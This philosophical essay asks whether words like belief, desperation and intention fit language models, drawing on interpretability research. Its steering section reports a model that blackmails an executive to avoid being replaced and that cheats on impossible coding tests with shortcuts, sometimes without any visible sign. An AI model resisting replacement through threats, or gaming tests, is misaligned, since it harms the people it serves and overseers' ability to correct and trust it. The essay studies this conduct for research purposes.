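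Another possibility is make-believe, which Mallory (2023) defends in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. Cappelen and Dever object that people can stop a game of make-believe, but can't simply stop taking ChatGPT to answer them. This objection isn't decisive, because responses to fiction can also be involuntary, as when many people can't help feeling sorry for a character in a film.

### Quasi-belief

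In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers says that a system "quasi-believes" something if we can interpret its behaviour, under a suitable scheme, as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers offers the definition only for the new word. Suppose a coding assistant keeps using functions that exist only on Linux. Two programmers who disagree about whether language models have beliefs can still agree that the assistant quasi-believes the program is for Linux, and predict that mentioning Windows will change which functions it uses.

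In 1977 McCarthy considered calling such states pseudo-beliefs, and Dennett didn't mind "belief-analogues". Chalmers defines his term, "quasi-belief", more carefully, but it keeps the structure of mental vocabulary, because quasi-beliefs combine with quasi-desires to explain actions just as beliefs combine with desires. The prefix removes only the claim that the system really believes something. People may also hear "quasi-belief" as a denial that models have real beliefs, though Chalmers leaves that question open.

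Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could also be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. Congdon feels that ELIZA and a language model differ by more than degree, and holds that philosophers will eventually have to decide which systems have actual beliefs. However, the interpretation of ELIZA soon fails to fit its behavior. Something that wanted to know about a user's family would use what it learned, whereas ELIZA follows a few rules for turning statements into questions, and those rules predict its replies better than a quasi-desire does.

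Someone might also object that language models contradict themselves too often to have even quasi-beliefs. Chalmers answers that a core of consistent behaviour is enough. If a model's answers about geography are consistent but its answers about its own preferences change in every conversation, we can ascribe to it quasi-beliefs about geography but not about its preferences.

### Which thing has the belief

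Chalmers also argues that users talk to a virtual entity that exists only as long as the memory of a particular conversation, not to the trained model or the computer it runs on. This fits Smolin and Wilder's results, in which the degree of belief depended partly on the conversation.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argued that context and role-play make it harder to ascribe beliefs to language models than to animals. A dog that has seen someone hide a biscuit under a cup will go to the cup whether its owner or a stranger lets it off the lead. Nobody can change most of what the dog seems to believe just by saying a sentence to it. But if a user tells a language model to answer as a medieval astronomer, it will say that the sun goes round the earth, and may defend this fairly well with medieval arguments.

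When a language model plays an astronomer who believes the sun moves, we could say that the model believes the earth moves and is playing a part, that the conversation contains a character who believes the sun moves, or that nothing here believes anything. All three descriptions predict the same answers as long as the role lasts. If the user drops the game and asks for help with a telescope, the first description predicts that the model will answer with modern astronomy, but the model may take the request as part of the game. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) discusses the philosopher Jonathan Birch's "illusionist" view that such characters exist only in the user's mind and have no beliefs. Even an illusionist can predict what the astronomer will say by working out what he would believe, as readers do with Sherlock Holmes.

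The choice of vocabulary matters most when a system is accused of deception. To deceive someone, a system has to represent one thing as true and say another in order to make a listener believe it. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers often read too much into anecdotes. They asked for restraint with mental words where no experiment has shown that a system represents one thing and says another. Suppose researchers tell a model to play a ruthless trader, and it then says something false about a trade. It may only be writing what such a trader would say. The case for deception would be stronger if the model gave the true account when it had no reason to mislead, and if it stopped making the false claim once the listener could no longer affect the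 outcome. Researchers can still use mental words under this standard, but they have to test what those words imply.

### Indispensability as evidence

List wants to use Dennett's intentional stance without making agency depend on an interpreter. For him, successful explanations from that stance are only evidence that a system is an agent, and the evidence is especially good if we can't explain the system without them. He compares this evidence to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because their best explanations need it.

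Part of List's argument concerns causes. When a committee member raises an arm to vote yes, we cite the intention to vote yes as the cause, because without it the arm would have stayed down, and with it the arm would also have gone up in other similar circumstances. We can't use the exact state of the member's brain to work out what would have happened in similar circumstances, because that state is far too specific. List draws on the philosopher John Campbell's idea of control variables, which are quantities we can change to produce systematic changes in the outcomes we care about. Campbell held that human action has such variables at the psychological level but none at the physical level.

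An engineer may again prefer to talk about a world model and an objective. List has a good answer, because he defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to bring about. On these definitions, the engineer has said that the model has beliefs and desires. But a thermostat may then have them too. List accepts that agency can be rich or narrow, so he could put the thermostat at the narrow end, as McCarthy did.

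Campbell's claim about the physical level is harder to apply to machines. The developers of a language model can read and adjust every number inside it, which neuroscientists can't do with every neuron in a committee member's brain. The developers may be able to find a control variable among those numbers.

### A direction called "desperate"

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for such variables in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the most capable models. They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write short stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200 stories. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a story about desperation, for example,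 had to convey it through what people did, said and thought.

They then ran the stories through the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each step. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories, starting from the fiftieth word or word-piece, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. In a toy version with three numbers, if the average is (3, 1, 2) for the desperate stories and (1, 1, 1) overall, the difference, (2, 0, 1), is the "desperate" vector, a direction in which activity can move. They also removed the main patterns that appear in emotionally neutral dialogues. How strongly a vector is active at some later moment is measured by how far the model's activity points in its direction.

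To test whether the vectors were only picking up emotional words, Sofroniew and colleagues used prompts that differed in a single number. In one version, a user says they took a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and "calm" became less active. In another version, the user feels great, is free of pain and wants more Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was still more active for 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000. The difference was slight in the early stages of processing and grew in later ones, where the model combined the number with the words around it. So the vector was tracking the danger of the dose, which the cheerful user hadn't mentioned.

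They also changed the model's activity directly, a technique called steering. While the model runs, researchers add a small multiple of a vector to its activity, or subtract it. One test used an early snapshot of the model, because the final version too readily suspected a test and never resorted to blackmail in it. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In one scenario, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Sofroniew and colleagues then steered it with a strength of 0.05, which means 5% of the usual size of its activity:

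| Change to the model's activity | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |

Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both made blackmail rarer, so the effects didn't simply depend on whether the mood was good or bad. Adding a little "angry" made blackmail more common, but when a lot was added, the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

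A second experiment used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers, with a time limit about five times too short. The model could cheat by checking whether the first few numbers were evenly spaced and, if so, using a formula that would give wrong answers for many other lists. Across the seven tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when Sofroniew and colleagues strongly subtracted "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strongly added it. When they subtracted "calm", the model often wrote in capitals and talked openly about cheating. When they added "desperate" in the list task, it cheated more but its text showed no clear sign of emotion, so someone reading only the text would have had little reason to suspect the cause.

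### Whether the word is still needed

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, argues that people who describe the model as acting "desperate" are pointing to "a specific, measurable pattern of neural activity". It adds that anyone who refuses to reason about models in human terms is likely to miss important behaviour or fail to understand it.

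The first of these claims partly undermines the second. If researchers have found the pattern, they can give it any name, such as "direction D". "Adding D at strength 0.05 raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%" is as short as the original and is supported by the same evidence. The only mental word left is arguably "blackmail", since a threat involves intent, and an engineer could replace it with a description of the emails. D is also a control variable in Campbell's sense, and researchers can specify it with a list of numbers. They therefore don't need the word "desperate" by definition, for deduction or for brevity when describing the effects they have already measured in this model.

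But D belongs to one model. Another model has different numbers, and probably more or fewer of them, so D would be useless there. To find its counterpart, researchers would repeat the procedure, which begins with a request for stories about desperate characters. An engineer can correctly reply that the procedure only mentions the word "desperate" in a prompt, so it gives a general definition without ascribing desperation to any machine. Still, the engineer would have had no reason to choose that word without knowing how desperate people behave, so the definition, like Craig's axioms, depends on the theory it replaces.

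The name also helps people predict when a direction will be active in cases that nobody has measured. A label like "D" gives no hint of this, but someone who hears that it is the "desperate" direction might guess that it becomes more active as a program keeps failing its tests, and Sofroniew and colleagues observed this. They also saw it become active deep in a long coding session, when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a limited budget and still had work to do.

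Other guesses based on the name "desperation" would be wrong. The model could cheat in calm, methodical prose, whereas we expect desperate people to sound desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas we expect a person's desperation to last for a while. The same vectors also serve for the assistant, the user and characters in stories, rather than belonging to any one of them. The researchers looked for a separate, lasting record of a character's emotional state and didn't find a convincing one, though they note that the model can look back at earlier text when needed.

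For reasons like these, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think the vectors represent concepts of emotions and aren't emotions themselves. A novelist can think about desperation all morning without being desperate. When a person is afraid, attention narrows and decisions speed up, and these changes last until the danger has passed. Goldenberg and Gross argue that nothing similar happens in the model, where each step of calculation has a fixed structure. They don't think emotions require a body, and they point out that a crowd can be afraid collectively. They would accept that a language model has emotions if its attention, processing speed and responses changed in the right ways.

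Goldenberg and Gross make a weaker argument when they find it suspicious that the model has one consistent vector for each emotion, since the same human emotion goes with different brain activity on different occasions. Averaging over 1,200 stories produces a single vector however much the stories vary. Steering also greatly changes which responses are likely, which is part of what Goldenberg and Gross ask for. Sofroniew and colleagues agree that the vectors represent concepts, and they do not claim that the model feels anything. They answer the comparison with a novelist by arguing that the model does its work by playing the assistant, so the emotions it represents for that character affect what actually happens.

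"It represents the concept of desperation" is more cautious than "it is desperate", but it still uses a mental word. A phrase such as "it is running out of acceptable options" avoids the word, and might lead engineers to make the same predictions about failed tests and token budgets, with fewer wrong ones about tone of voice. Researchers could test this by giving each description to a different group of engineers and asking them to predict when direction D will be active in new situations. If the group without the mental word did as well, "desperate" would be useful for finding the direction but unnecessary afterwards.

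### Looking for beliefs inside the model

The "desperate" vector also leaves out most of what we would want to know about the blackmail. In one steered run, the model reasoned that the company was about to destroy it and that only the executive could stop this. The vector doesn't contain these claims, which can be true or false. Chalmers set out a programme for finding such contents in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It aims to explain an AI system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting the window open. He calls the central challenge "thought logging", or keeping a running record of what the system believes, wants and so on.

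Researchers already have partial methods for finding beliefs in a language model. They often train a probe, a small separate network that sees only the model's internal activity, to tell true sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" from false ones. If the probe then succeeds with new sentences, the model's activity presumably contains information about truth. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews the mixed results. An early probe trained on affirmative sentences failed when researchers added "not". Later probes did better, and one study found two directions in the model's activity related to truth, one that works for sentences in general and one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative.

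The researcher's choice of vocabulary affects what a probe can find. A model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and never shown a board, developed an internal record of the position. Friedman and Duede point out that probes for "black" and "white" squares gave very different results from probes for whose turn or piece it was from the player's point of view. A researcher who probed only for black and white could have wrongly concluded that the model had no simple record of the board. Probes for "believes" and "wants" could mislead in the same way if a model's states don't fit those categories.

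Friedman and Duede's main objection is that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something is to rely on it for some purpose without necessarily believing it, as a lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent. Either state would guide what the lawyer says and have to fit with the lawyer's other statements, so we have to vary the situation to find out which it is. A belief should change with the evidence but not with the stakes alone, whereas the lawyer will stop relying on the client's innocence when deciding whether to lend the client money. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to test a model's behaviour under different prompts, tools, conversation histories and training before drawing conclusions from its internals. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience to trying to discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own.

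Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, it can settle on "hat" as the last word several words in advance, while "cat" continues to affect what it writes. The philosopher Williams took this as evidence against a firm intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people with firm intentions also keep a backup plan and choose their steps so that they can switch to it. Researchers might be able to decide between these readings by making "hat" impossible halfway through the line and seeing what the model does, but not by just looking at the two words inside the model.

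Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful about looking inside, because researchers have complete access to a language model's internal activity and nothing like it for a human brain. They argue that models have internal representations but agree that the evidence about dispositions to act isn't decisive. The emotion study suggests that the two approaches work best together, since researchers who steer a model change something inside it and then measure what it does. To test for a belief, researchers could look for the activity that represents "the company will replace me at five o'clock", change it to "next year", and see whether the model still writes the threatening email.

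Friedman and Duede also say that scientists can study the behaviour of language models while largely setting aside whether the models have mental states. That is true of the measurements, which record prompts and the resulting text. But researchers would think to raise the stakes while holding the evidence fixed only if they already had the distinction between believing something and merely accepting it. So the hypothesis comes from mental vocabulary, even when researchers don't want to use that vocabulary in their conclusions.
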